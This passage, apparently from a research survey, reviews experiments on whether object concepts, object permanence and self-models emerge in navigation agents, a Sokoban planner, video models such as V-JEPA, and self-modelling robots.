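The blind agents' memory contained information about their own past. A decoding network could use an agent's memory to estimate where the agent had been 100 steps earlier, with an average error of one metre. The error was 3.2 metres when the network was given a memory from a different trip. An agent's route is the result of its own actions, and what it retained affected its later choices, so in a weak sense the agent remembered its own actions.

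However, the agents seem to have retained mainly information about the house, not a record of their actions. Wijmans and colleagues examined 216 trials and found that in 62 percent the agent made at least one detour, going out and coming back in a rough loop. These detours averaged 101 steps. A record of actions would include them along with the useful parts of the route, but the decoding network was worse at reconstructing positions from detours than from the rest of the route. Poor decoding doesn't prove that the information is gone, but the second agents, which worked from the same memories, also left the detours out.

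It is hard to tell whether the agents remembered their own actions or only the path they took. They received their exact position at every step, so they could have stored where they had been without storing what they did. Their own actions were also the only thing that ever moved them, so the path and the actions always went together. The obvious test would be to carry an agent part of the way, as Held and Hein carried their kittens. If the agent's memory differed depending on whether it had walked or been carried along the same stretch, that memory would contain more than a path. Wijmans and colleagues did not run this test.

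The transplants show that an agent can use a memory of a trip it didn't make. The second agents had trained with borrowed memories, so this doesn't show that the first agents would fail to notice if someone replaced theirs. But each house contained only one agent at a time, so a mark for "I did this" would have been useless because every memory would have had it. There is no reason to expect agents to develop a sense of their own past actions in such a setting, and the experiment provides no sign that they did.

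### Plans on a Sokoban board

Unlike the blind agents, the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied acts on objects. It pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. It can make mistakes that it can't undo, so planning ahead helps. Its network has three recurrent layers, each arranged as a grid that matches the board, with 32 units for every square. The network runs through its layers three times before each move. The agent was trained on 250 million moves, with reward for getting boxes onto targets.

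Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the agent would step onto a given square later in the game and, if so, from which direction it would next arrive. They also trained probes to predict whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. The simplest probes used only the square's own 32 units and had just 160 adjustable numbers each, far too few to work out a plan. Adding the neighbouring squares' units hardly improved the predictions, so the network stores this information square by square.

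When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly joined up into paths from boxes to targets. The paths changed as the network ran. In one example, the arrows first followed a short route that wouldn't work, then switched to a longer one that would. The network built paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once, which resembles bidirectional search.

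Networks of this type solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving, and this ability appeared during training at about the same time as the plans. They also outperform MuZero at Sokoban, although MuZero uses explicit search.

The plans also affect what the agent does. By altering them, Bush and colleagues could make the agent carry out the new plan instead of just playing badly.

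### Boxes or squares

A left arrow on a square indicates that a box will leave that square to the left, but doesn't identify which box. If two boxes are going to cross the square, the arrow refers to whichever goes next. This is closer to a record of what happens in each place than of what happens to each object. However, the researchers chose to look for information about squares, which seemed natural for a network built as a grid, so their probes don't rule out that the network also represents boxes in some other way.

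Later work on the same type of network suggests that it separates boxes to some extent. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network and found that it handles each box separately instead of forming a single representation of the board. Particular units represent moving in a particular direction from a square, and learned filters extend a path from one square to the next. When paths compete, the strength of their activity determines which one survives.

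Treating boxes separately is the kind of saving the economy argument predicts. But the network doesn't need to recognise a box as the one it pushed ten moves ago, because every box is in view and any box can go on any target.

The plans contain no memory of past actions either. Once the agent has stepped onto a square, the correct prediction for that square becomes its next visit, or "never" if it won't return. In Sokoban the current board contains everything about the past that matters for winning, so the agent loses nothing by forgetting its moves. The network represents where its own piece will go, but only one piece moves without being pushed, so the network can plan for that piece without representing it as itself, as in Perry's argument about Z-land.

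The agent also didn't have to discover that there were boxes, because its input was a symbolic description of what was on each square, not a picture. In *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, a review of how researchers study objects in AI, Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) criticise the general practice of testing one capability while supplying what other capabilities would normally produce. They think this does the hard cognitive work for the agent.

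### Reward and pixels alone

An agent that learns from images has to find the objects itself, and training it with rewards may not make it do so. Davidson (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo while avoiding animals. Some agents received only the last four screen images. Others also received eight masks for each image, each showing the location of one kind of object, such as floes or the igloo. A hand-written program made the masks from the colours and locations on the screen.

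After the equivalent of about a week of human play, the agents that saw only the screen averaged 9,748 points. Those that also had the masks averaged 14,277, and those with only the masks averaged about the same, 14,698. Making the screen-only network larger didn't help. If the screen-only agents had already formed equally useful representations of the objects, the masks should have added little.

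The agents without masks also often failed to recognise that they were about to complete a level when the finished igloo stood against a dark background. The igloo looked the same as in earlier levels, and the agents had met the dark background in training, so they seem to have learned something about the whole picture instead of about the igloo. Davidson also mentions an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) in which people relied heavily on seeing a game's contents as objects, while trained agents did no worse when they couldn't see them that way.

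This result comes from only one game. The agents learned how valuable each action was but, as far as anyone knows, didn't evaluate sequences of actions. The masks also marked kinds of things rather than individual objects, so all the floes shared one mask. The result counts against the idea that learning to act well is enough to produce object representations, but it doesn't show what a planner would learn.

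### Remembering which box

In the experiments so far, the agent never had to find anything hidden in a container. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards mental time travel*, built a task much closer to the two drawers. A simulated agent is fixed in place in a room, facing three identical boxes. One at a time, the objects inside jump out of their boxes a few times and go back in. The lids then close, and the agent has to turn away. Finally, it receives an instruction to go to the box with a particular object and earns a reward if it picks the right box.

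The researchers compared an LSTM, TransformerXL and their own design, HCAM, as memories in otherwise similar agents. TransformerXL can attend to every step within a fixed window of the past. HCAM divides the past into stretches of equal length and stores each in full along with a short summary. To retrieve something, it compares the current situation with the summaries, then looks in detail only at the most relevant stretches. If it has stored 50 stretches of 32 steps and consults four of them, it makes 50 + 4 × 32 = 178 comparisons instead of 1,600.

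The LSTM agents never learned the task, even with no delay between objects. The TransformerXL agents learned the no-delay version slowly and unreliably. With 30-second delays after each object, the TransformerXL agents stayed close to chance despite twice as much training, while the HCAM agents did well. Each condition had only three runs, but the differences were large.

All of these agents had the same reason to track hidden objects, but most failed to. This suggests that an agent that needs a capacity will acquire it only if its architecture and training make it learnable. Agents can also fail when the information they need is available. In another task, agents had to remember which of several dancers had performed a certain dance, and the TransformerXL agents did worse with eight dances even though the whole task fit inside their context window.

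The blind agents used an LSTM to remember hundreds of steps, but an LSTM failed in the three-box task. A likely reason is the timing of the rewards. The blind agents received a reward or penalty at every step, which continually indicated whether they were getting closer. In the three-box task, the reward came only after the final choice, long after the agent had to store something.

Lampinen and colleagues also trained all their agents to reproduce the current image and instruction as outputs, and they report that agents, even those with HCAM, couldn't learn these tasks without this extra training. It forces the network to encode what it sees before any reward shows that the information matters. The agents' success technically counts as emergent because nobody told them which box an object was in, but it depended on a memory store that the designers built and on a training objective that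 filled the store with visual detail.

The successful agents also didn't need to keep track of the objects while they were hidden. The boxes never moved, so an agent could wait for the instruction, recall the moment when the right object jumped out, and go to that place. This strategy satisfies the behavioural definition of object permanence, but it would fail if someone secretly swapped two boxes. The agent could only watch while the objects appeared, so it had no action of its own to remember.

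Agents can also remember things for longer than their training required. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to learn the names of new objects and use them within a single episode. Agents with HCAM could still find objects by those names four episodes later, even after learning other names in between. Nayebi's theorem shows only which distinctions an agent must keep. A memory that stores almost everything can keep many more, so an agent might hold traces of its own actions before any task makes them useful.

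### Hidden rewards in Animal-AI

Animal-AI is a simulated three-dimensional world in which researchers give agents tests from animal and infant psychology. The object permanence tests that Burden and colleagues used include cup tasks and grid tasks. In the cup tasks, a reward drops behind one of several barriers, and the agent has to choose a ramp that it can't come back from. In the grid tasks, the reward falls into one of up to 12 holes.

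The remaining kind is based on an experiment with day-old chicks. A reward rolls away from the agent and the lights go out. In the dark, something deflects the reward behind a barrier. When the lights come back on, the agent can't see the reward, but there is only one place where it could be.

The chick tasks expose the "fraudsters", invented agents that always go to where they last saw the reward. That rule works in the cup and grid tasks, but in the chick tasks it leads them into lava. Only 36 of the 586 tasks with a hidden reward were chick tasks, and the two fraudsters had overall success rates of 99 and 94 percent. A trained agent could easily learn the same rule if the rule earned a reward nearly every time.

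Agents also differ widely in basic skills. In an earlier Animal-AI competition, the success rates of 68 entrants ranged from 4 to 99 percent on 69 simple tasks, most of which required reaching a reward. The battery therefore includes matching control tasks in which the reward stays visible, to identify agents that fail because they lack these skills.

*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested two learning methods on three object permanence tasks. PPO adjusts an agent's behaviour directly, while Dreamer-v3 learns a model of the world and trains the agent on sequences that the model generates. Children did well on all the tasks, but the trained agents' performance was mixed, so a learned world model evidently doesn't guarantee reliable object permanence.

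In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), agents trained with each of these two methods learned to forage from small images in a million steps. Over 100 episodes, Dreamer-v3's results didn't differ significantly from those of a simple hand-coded agent. Dreamer-v3's difficulties with hidden objects are therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to see and steer, but its good foraging doesn't show that it understood more than the hand-coded agent did.

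Rutar and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks can detect separate aspects of object understanding but can't detect when an agent fails to combine them. For example, a robot that can find a key in a drawer should also be able to infer that the key leaves less room there for a spoon. A more important limitation here is that in all three kinds of test Burden and colleagues used, the reward disappears independently of what the agent does. An agent that passed them all might still be unable to find something it had put away itself.

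### An agent that predicts its own mistakes

Simulated agents can also have a self-model because their designers gave them one. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, put an agent in a simulated room with one or two objects and gave it no external goal. It could move around and push nearby objects. One network, the world-model, learned how the agent's actions related to what the agent saw. In one version, it learned this by working out which action the agent had taken from a series of images.

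A separate network, the self-model, learned to predict how large the world-model's errors would be over the next few steps if the agent took a given action. The agent then favoured actions with large predicted errors. This is a simple form of curiosity, since an agent learns most easily where it still makes mistakes.

The agent first learned to predict the effects of its own movement. Once it could do this easily, its largest prediction errors occurred around objects, and it began to spend more time with them. When two objects were present, it tended to bring them together. Its world-model also became better at detecting, locating and recognising objects than one trained on random actions.

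The researchers designed the self-model, chose what it would predict and told the agent to seek out errors. The agent's interest in objects emerged without a specific reward. This is some evidence that acting helps an agent learn about objects, although the room contained little else that could have interested it. The improvement in recognising objects also doesn't show that the agent would expect them to still exist when out of sight.

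The self-model fits the definition used here because it represents a state of the agent (how well it can predict) and the agent uses it to choose actions. But it predicts errors in the near future and keeps no record of the agent's past actions. It also doesn't represent who caused an event. The world-model can infer actions from images without identifying who acted, because nobody else was in the room. Adding a second agent that pushes the same objects would make a good test of authorship, because the world-model would have to learn to distinguish the two agents' actions.

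### What simulation leaves out

The blind agents' world had no noise. A command to move forward always moved an agent exactly 25 centimetres unless something was in the way, so any other result meant a collision. A real robot's wheels can slip on carpet, so it has to work out whether it hit something, slipped or misread its sensor. The agents also received their exact position, so they didn't have to work out how to separate their own movement from changes in the world. Wijmans and colleagues mention that other navigation agents have coped with more realistic sensors and movements, but navigating well in those conditions doesn't show what the agents remember.

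An agent has less reason to remember its actions in a simulation without noise. If a simulated gripper always puts a key where the agent intends, the agent can learn as much by glancing at the result as by remembering the attempt. A robot that sometimes drops things out of view has more to gain from remembering that it tried to put the key in the left drawer and that its grip felt loose.

However, simulation allows far more practice than a physical robot could get. A robot taking one step per second would need about 63 years to match the blind agents' two billion steps. An ability that emerges after that much experience might never emerge in a robot that learns only in its owner's kitchen.

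The blind agents also lost their memories after each trip, which lasted at most 2,000 steps. A robot in a home has to deal with the results of what it did last week, including things it has since forgotten. But its actions may also leave helpful traces that a simulation omits, such as a drawer left slightly open.

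## What image and video models learn about objects without acting

Unlike the simulated agents, many networks have no body, never choose an action, and learn only from photographs or videos. If object concepts arise in these networks, then planning is not necessary for such concepts. Finding them in a planning robot would then be weaker evidence that planning produced them, since the robot could have acquired them by watching.

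The comparison is flawed because people choose where to point cameras, and instructional videos often show people opening drawers and putting things away. A network that learns from these videos benefits from people's actions, even though it takes none of its own.

### Grouping the parts of a picture

To treat a key as one object, a system has to group the teeth with the handle and separate both from the table underneath, which is called object binding. A vision transformer, a common type of image network, has no built-in way to do this. It divides a picture into a grid of small squares called patches and computes a list of numbers for each one, which it updates layer by layer using information from the other patches.

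Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether these numbers contain information about which patches belong together. They took networks that had already finished training and left them unchanged. Then they trained a probe on pairs of patches from photographs in which people had outlined the objects. If x and y are a network's activity for two patches, the probe's estimate of the probability that both show the same object is

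$$p(\text{same}) = \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$$

The matrices W₁ and W₂ shorten each patch's list of numbers. The probe multiplies the two short lists entry by entry, adds the products and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1.

A simpler probe, which scores each patch and adds the two scores, did much worse than the probe that multiplies. In a picture with two keys, the simpler probe's average total for one patch from each key is always halfway between its average totals for two patches of the first key and two of the second. It therefore can't give high totals to both kinds of matching pair and low totals to mixed pairs, as the multiplying probe can.

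Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is correct 72.6 percent of the time. The probe's accuracy depended on how the network had been trained:

| Network | Training task | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (large) | Produce matching descriptions of altered versions of one image | 90.2% |
| Supervised | Name the main object in a photograph | 84.2% |
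| CLIP | Match images with their captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in missing parts of an image | 76.3% |

The probe made almost two thirds fewer errors with DINOv2 than a constant answer of "different", but only about 14 percent fewer with MAE. All four models are vision transformers, so the architecture alone doesn't produce binding. Human-provided labels and captions identify objects, which may explain some of the binding in the supervised network and CLIP. DINOv2 was trained without labels or captions, so it is the clearest case of emergent binding.

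The information also distinguishes objects of the same kind. A probe that first assigned each patch to a category, such as "car", and then compared categories did worse. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe increasingly grouped patches by individual car, but in later layers it grouped all the red cars together.

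To test whether DINOv2 uses this information, the researchers took the part of its activity that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of each image. A program then used the network's activity to outline individual objects, and its overlap with the true outlines fell from 35.1 to 28.2 percent. The network also did worse at its own training task, which suggests that binding may arise because it helps with that task. When the researchers instead strengthened the correct grouping, the overlap rose to 37.0 percent. This is better evidence than the shuffling, which might have damaged other information too. But the gain is small, and the researchers supplied the correct grouping themselves. They don't claim to have shown that binding improves performance on other tasks.

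### Nearby patches and distant ones

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the result depends on distance. In DINOv3, a newer version of the network, the probability of grouping two patches of a large object fell from 0.74 when they were less than three patches apart to 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. The decline fits the curve

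$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level at which it stops falling. On a second collection of photographs, λ was about 5.5 and c about 0.43. The part that depends on distance therefore shrinks by 63 percent every five or six patches. CLIP showed the same pattern, while in MAE there was hardly any binding to measure.

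The probe's accuracy varied with the objects being compared, which changes what the 90 percent figure means. It correctly grouped 97.5 percent of pairs within objects two to four patches in size, but only 61.6 percent within objects of 64 patches or more. It was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same category than two of different categories. Similarity in appearance explained less than half of this gap.

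Singal points out that some decline with distance is expected, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. More importantly, the remaining link between distant patches reflects the object's category. The network may link the two ends of a long sofa partly because both are sofa, which would also link them to another sofa beside it.

Singal tested only pairs of patches, so the network could still represent the sofa as a single thing by following the strong links from each patch to the next. But the results don't support the claim that the network has a stable representation of each individual object. A robot would most need such a representation when objects are identical, such as two matching keys on a table, and the binding signal is least reliable in those cases. Le Hir and colleagues' simulated agent had similar trouble with identical objects, although it could move its sensor.

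Even perfect binding would not amount to object permanence, because a hidden object, such as a key in a closed drawer, has no patches in the image to group.

### Prediction error as surprise

Tests of permanence need video. Researchers have adapted the violation-of-expectation method from looking-time studies of infants by measuring a model's prediction error instead of how long it looks. The model receives two clips that match except for one impossible event. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side, and in the other it never reappears. The score for the pair is

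$$S = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}}$$

where each E is the average prediction error for a clip. A positive score counts as correct, so guessing gives 50 percent. Researchers call the error "surprise", but the word implies nothing about feelings.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this method to V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. One part of V-JEPA turns a video into an internal description, and another learns to predict the description of the parts that researchers have masked. Because it predicts this description rather than every pixel, it can ignore details such as the exact flicker of leaves. Nobody gave it labels for objects or trained it to detect impossible events.

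V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98 percent of pairs on the IntPhys test, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel. On object permanence, five smaller V-JEPA models averaged 86, 71 and 72 percent on the three tests, while 20 untrained networks scored between 51 and 54 percent. But the trained models were not significantly better than the untrained ones on solidity or collisions. V-JEPA beat chance on IntPhys after training on just 128 hours of video.

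VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. MAE, which had the weakest binding, also learned by reconstructing missing parts of images. Whether a passive network learns about objects therefore seems to depend heavily on what it has to predict.

The V-JEPA results are good evidence that a system can pass some tests of object permanence without ever having planned or acted, but they aren't evidence of lasting memory. V-JEPA processes a short window of frames, which may still include some from before the ball disappeared. If it does, the model can use those frames directly and doesn't need to remember the ball. Once they leave the window, the model has no record of the ball. Garrido and colleagues also chose the window length that gave each model its best result on each property, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

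### IntPhys 2

The scenes in the original IntPhys are simple. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos, with longer occlusions and cameras that sometimes turn away and back. The videos come in groups of four. In one group, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick obstacle, and it either continues straight or changes direction. Going straight is possible only on the clear path, and changing direction is possible only when the obstacle is there, so a model cannot succeed just because one outcome looks unusual.

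| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| Humans | not tested here | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA scored almost perfectly on the first test but close to chance on the second. It may have learned expectations that hold only in simple scenes. Alternatively, the longer occlusions may have exceeded its short memory, in which case it might expect objects to persist but lose track of them. The overall scores don't distinguish between these explanations. They also date from 2025, and video models have changed so much since then that the scores are a poor guide to the best current systems.

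In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tried to improve performance by training V-JEPA on video closer to what children see, using 472 hours of footage from head cameras worn by three young children. The model scored 50 percent on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of mostly internet video, scored 52 percent in the same comparison.

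Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics by relating their own movements to what they see. A network that learns from a child's camera is much like Held and Hein's carried kittens, since its view changes with movements it didn't make. But this experiment doesn't show that the network falls short because it lacks movement data, because the 472 hours of video are a small fraction of what a child sees and the researchers didn't train a model with movement data for comparison.

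A model can also score correctly because of its error in the wrong part of the image. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, compared a model's error over the whole image with its error at the place and time of the violation. For one V-JEPA model, the two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7 percent). This figure exaggerates the problem because it comes from early in training, when the model was right on fewer than half of the pairs by either measure. By the end of training, the measures differed on about 11 percent of pairs.

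The model that Su and colleagues trained scored about 80 percent by the usual measure on video pairs that tested whether objects move along continuous paths, but only 54 percent when Xu and Cai counted just the error at the violation. Much of its apparent success must have come from differences elsewhere in the videos. The same change raised a larger V-JEPA model's score from about 68 to 73 percent, so the usual measure doesn't always overstate performance.

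### Loci-Looped and its slots

Prediction errors also show little about how a model organises what it has learned. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) notes this limitation in physical reasoning benchmarks generally. The organisation is easier to see in Loci-Looped, an earlier model described in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023), because Traub, Becker and colleagues designed much of that organisation themselves.

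They gave Loci-Looped a set of slots, each meant to process one object, with separate codes for the object's appearance and position. It also computes each object's full outline and the fraction that something else is hiding. A component called the percept gate combines what the model currently observes with what it predicted:

$$G = \alpha\,\tilde{G} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{G}$$

Here G is the object's updated appearance code, G̃ comes from the current frame, and Ĝ is the prediction. A similar equation updates the object's position. When α is 0, the gate is closed and the model uses only its prediction.

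The designers thus built in the idea that a scene consists of objects that can hide one another. The model still had to learn which parts of the image to put in each slot, how objects move and when to close the gate. It learned these mainly by predicting the next frame, with a small penalty for opening the gate. Traub and colleagues removed an explicit training objective, used in the model's predecessor, for keeping hidden objects in memory.

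The model was trained on 1,000 synthetic videos and tested on 35 in which objects passed behind a large screen. For 96.6 percent of the slots that had begun tracking an object before it disappeared, the model's estimate of its position was still accurate when the object left the scene. This fell to 7.4 percent without the percept gate, and to 43.6 percent with a fixed rule that closed the gate according to how much of the object was hidden, so learning to control the gate made a large difference.

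In other videos, an object went behind the screen and never came out. The model's prediction error rose when the object should have reappeared, and rose more clearly when the screen fell over and nothing was behind it. Between these events, the model's estimate of the object's position tended to stay behind the screen, although no object vanished in the training videos.

Unlike V-JEPA, Loci-Looped doesn't store earlier frames, so its prediction that the object will reappear must depend on information it has carried forward. This is more convincing evidence of permanence, and it extends what Munakata and colleagues found with their much simpler network. But a designer had already provided the model with slots for objects, so the result doesn't show that slots and permanence would emerge together from watching. The videos were also very simple, with objects that moved at constant speed and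 never collided.

### Training video generators on hidden objects

Newer video generators produce realistic footage, but objects that pass behind a screen sometimes fail to reappear or come out in the wrong place. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test and a training set to address this. A generator receives a text prompt and the first 2.5 seconds of an animation, and has to produce the next few seconds.

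The animations come from 150 programs, each of which can produce many versions of one scene. Ninety programs test permanence with objects that pass behind something, are covered by a moving screen, or sit in containers that may move. The other 60 test solidity with barriers, falling objects and collisions.

The container tasks are the closest to the swapped-drawers case. In one, three identical cups sit on a turntable, with a ball under the front cup. The turntable rotates by half a turn, so the ball should now be under the cup at the back. Seedance 2.5, a commercial generator, rotated the turntable correctly but then lifted the front cup and showed the ball there. Its output fits the rule "go to where the object was last visible", which is the rule that defeated Burden and colleagues' method.

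Zhang and colleagues trained an existing model, Cosmos3-Nano, on 1.5 million of these animations and named the result PWM-WROP. Twenty people compared clips from 14 models in pairs, without knowing which model had made which clip. They judged how well each clip matched the text, how natural the motion looked and whether objects persisted. The researchers used these choices to calculate Elo ratings like those in chess, with an average of 1,500.

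PWM-WROP came third with a rating of 1,680, behind Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, which tied at 1,724. The margins of error overlap, so its exact place is uncertain. The next-best model that, like PWM-WROP, continues a video from its last frame scored 1,457, so raters would prefer PWM-WROP's clip to that model's about 78 percent of the time. PWM-WROP came first on tasks with objects behind a moving screen and third in the other two groups of permanence tasks, but eighth on collisions.

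These ratings don't show how much the training helped, because Cosmos3-Nano without the extra training was not among the 14 models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in architecture may explain part of the gap. The ratings are also relative, so a model could rank first while getting most tasks wrong. People served only as judges, so there is no human score for comparison.

The test set has two examples from each of the 150 programs that produced the training set, so it tested PWM-WROP on new versions of familiar scenes. Whether the model would do as well on a new kind of hiding is unknown. Its training also showed it the correct outcome every time, so its success doesn't show that object permanence emerges without such training. The outputs of the other 13 models are more relevant to that question, and they suggest that models trained on a great deal of video can produce convincing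 scenes without reliable object permanence.

### Turning away and back

Interactive world models generate video in response to commands that move the user around a scene. A user can test such a model for object permanence by turning away from something and then turning back. When Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025, it said the model's scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory that reaches back about one minute. If a user looks away from a bookcase and looks back within that time, the same books should still be there.

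A minute is much longer than the occlusions in the benchmarks, but too short for a household robot that needs to find a key it put away an hour ago. The figure is also the developer's own description, not an independent measurement. A model can pass the test just by reproducing how the bookcase looked in earlier frames. A harder test would be to leave a tap running into a plugged sink and look away. The water should be higher when the user looks back, so copying an old frame would give the wrong answer.

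### Actions that a watcher doesn't have

A network that only watches can't remember its own actions, because it takes none. At most it can remember what other people did, like the robot that watched a housemate put a key away.

A generator that extends its own video comes slightly closer to acting, because its earlier output becomes part of its later input. If it adds an extra ball by mistake, it may continue the scene as though the ball had always been there. Ortega and colleagues' self-deluding programs made a similar mistake when they treated their own choices as evidence about the world. Loci-Looped's percept gate keeps predictions and observations apart, but its predictions are not actions because the model cannot affect the scene it predicts.

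Video also doesn't show which changes the observer caused. When the view from a child's head camera swings to the left, the child may have turned, or a parent may have turned while carrying the child. Su and colleagues suggest using recordings that include data from an accelerometer, which measures how the camera moves, to help a model separate camera movement from movement in the room. But the accelerometer would give much the same readings whether the child or the parent turned. To separate those cases reliably, a model would also need a record of the child's motor commands.

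An interactive world model receives commands, so it can learn what changes tend to follow them, and a planner can use that information. However, the commands come from the user, and the model can generate the next frame without representing who sent them. If a robot used such a model to plan, another part of the robot would have to track which commands the robot had carried out and which it had only considered.

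## Robots that learn models of their own bodies and movements

Unlike a video model, a robot sends commands to its own motors. It can learn how its body is built and how it moves by comparing each command with what its sensors register next. Roboticists call the result a self-model, and some regard it as a first step towards self-awareness. In most studies, the designers decided that the robot would have a self-model and what it would represent, and the robot learned only the details. A 2026 paper makes the bolder claim that something like a self forms in a robot's controller without anyone designing it.

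### Learning a body by moving it

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that inferred the structure of its body from its own movements and used the resulting model to find a way of walking. After damage such as the loss of a leg, it could update the model and find a new way to walk. *On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the algorithm relied on a ready-made simulator. The robot therefore had to discover its own shape, but not how gravity or friction works.

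Lipson later worked with Boyuan Chen and others on a robot arm that learned a model of the space its body fills. In their 2022 study, described in Inverse's *Mind's Eye*, the arm learned this model by moving its joints at random in front of five cameras. A planner can use such a model to reject a movement in advance, for example because the elbow would hit a box. The arm had to touch a small red ball, first with any part of its body, then with its tip, and then while avoiding obstacles. It could also detect that a joint wasn't responding as predicted and change its strategy. Columbia Engineering gives the model's margin of error as 1 percent.

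According to Columbia Engineering's *Robot that can perceive its body has self-awareness, claim researchers* (2022), the developers called the robot self-aware and others disagreed. One academic expected the method to lead to useful applications, "but not self-awareness". Lipson told Columbia Engineering that self-modelling is "a primitive form of self-awareness", but that the kind in this study is trivial compared to that of humans. He told Inverse that the arm isn't self-aware in the human or even the animal sense. Given these concessions, the two sides hardly disagree about the arm itself. It uses a representation of its body to make predictions, so it has a self-model as defined here, but it doesn't need a record of its earlier movements to touch the ball.

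Lipson's laboratory has also tested such models by altering the robot's body. Columbia Engineering reports that researchers replaced a standard part of an earlier arm with a deformed one, and the arm collected new data by moving at random. Popular Science's *Like babies and dancers, this robot learns from studying itself* describes an arm that learned from video of itself. The researchers gave it a limb shaped as if a heavy load had bent it. After processing a video of the arm with this limb, the model refined its predictions and adjusted the arm's movements. Such tests are valuable because the body changes while the room stays the same, so if the model has to change too, it must contain information about the body.

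### When a body model is worth learning

A robot can also learn each task by trial and error, without a separate model of its body. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the two approaches on six simulated robots.

To build the self-model, a robot moved at random and recorded the positions and speeds of its joints, its velocity and its tilt. A network learned to predict the next readings from the current ones and the action. Another network then practised walking inside this model. It chose an action, received the predicted readings, and repeated this until the episode ended. The other approach used the same amount of data to learn the task directly.

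With 1,000 observed states, the benefit of the self-model increased with the robot's degrees of freedom (the independent ways its joints can move). A straight line accounted for 90 percent of the variation in benefit (R² = 0.90). Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that 90 percent of the improvement comes purely from increased complexity, which is too strong a claim for six robots. Robots with more joints also differ in other ways, such as how hard it is for them to stay upright.

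On a real robot with 12 degrees of freedom, the self-model improved performance by 3,000 percent after 6,000 observations. But without the self-model, this robot never managed to walk forward, so its baseline was close to zero and almost any success would be a huge percentage improvement.

A simulated robot that had learned to walk in its self-model also reused the model to learn to jump, without collecting any new data. This is a version of the economy argument. A robot uses the same body for all its tasks, so once it has learned about its body, it does not have to relearn it for each task.

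However, the self-model predicted how the body would move on a particular floor under a particular gravity. In a simulation that contains only the body, the floor and gravity, a model of the body is also a model of the world. Bongard and colleagues had separated the two by supplying the physics, but a network that learns only from movement data has no built-in way to separate them.

### One prediction with two uses

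A forward model predicts the sensory result of a motor command, much as an animal's brain does with an efference copy. *On the sense of agency and of object permanence in robots* (Bechtle, Schillaci and Hafner, 2016) used one to help a simulated humanoid robot tell its own movements from those of others and maintain a representation of an object hidden behind its arm. The robot moved only two joints, and the model predicted how many pixels would change in each area of the image.

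In 2018, Lang, Schillaci and Hafner, in *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network Model for Sense of Agency*, repeated both experiments with a real robot. They used a Nao, a humanoid robot with a camera in its forehead, and controlled four joints of its left arm. Their forward model was a network that learned the mapping

$$(S_t, M_t) \to \hat{I}_{t+1}$$

where S is the four current joint angles, M is the intended change in each, and Î is the predicted camera image, with 128 by 128 pixels. To collect training data, the robot carried out 500 random commands in front of a blue screen, which gave 23,945 examples. Nobody had to label them because the robot recorded its joint angles along with each image.

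In each of 20 trials, the robot then carried out a new command under two conditions. In one, only its arm could appear in view. In the other, something else also moved, such as a person's hand. For each frame, the researchers calculated the average difference between the actual and the predicted image:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \left| I(x) - \hat{I}(x) \right|$$

Here x is a pixel and N is the number of pixels. Across the 20 trials, the error averaged 15.3 without the external movement and 27.3 with it. It was higher with external movement in every trial, and significantly so in 18. In the other two, the robot's arm was so close to the camera that it blocked much of the view. When Lang and colleagues used only the frames in which the external object was visible, the differences in those two trials were also significant.

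This shows that prediction error is informative, but a robot in a kitchen has no matching recording to compare it with, so it would need a fixed threshold. In these data, a threshold of 20.8 would classify 39 of the 40 recordings correctly, but with a margin of only 0.05 on either side. In one trial, the robot's own arm alone produced an error of 27.1, higher than the errors in nine of the recordings with external movement.

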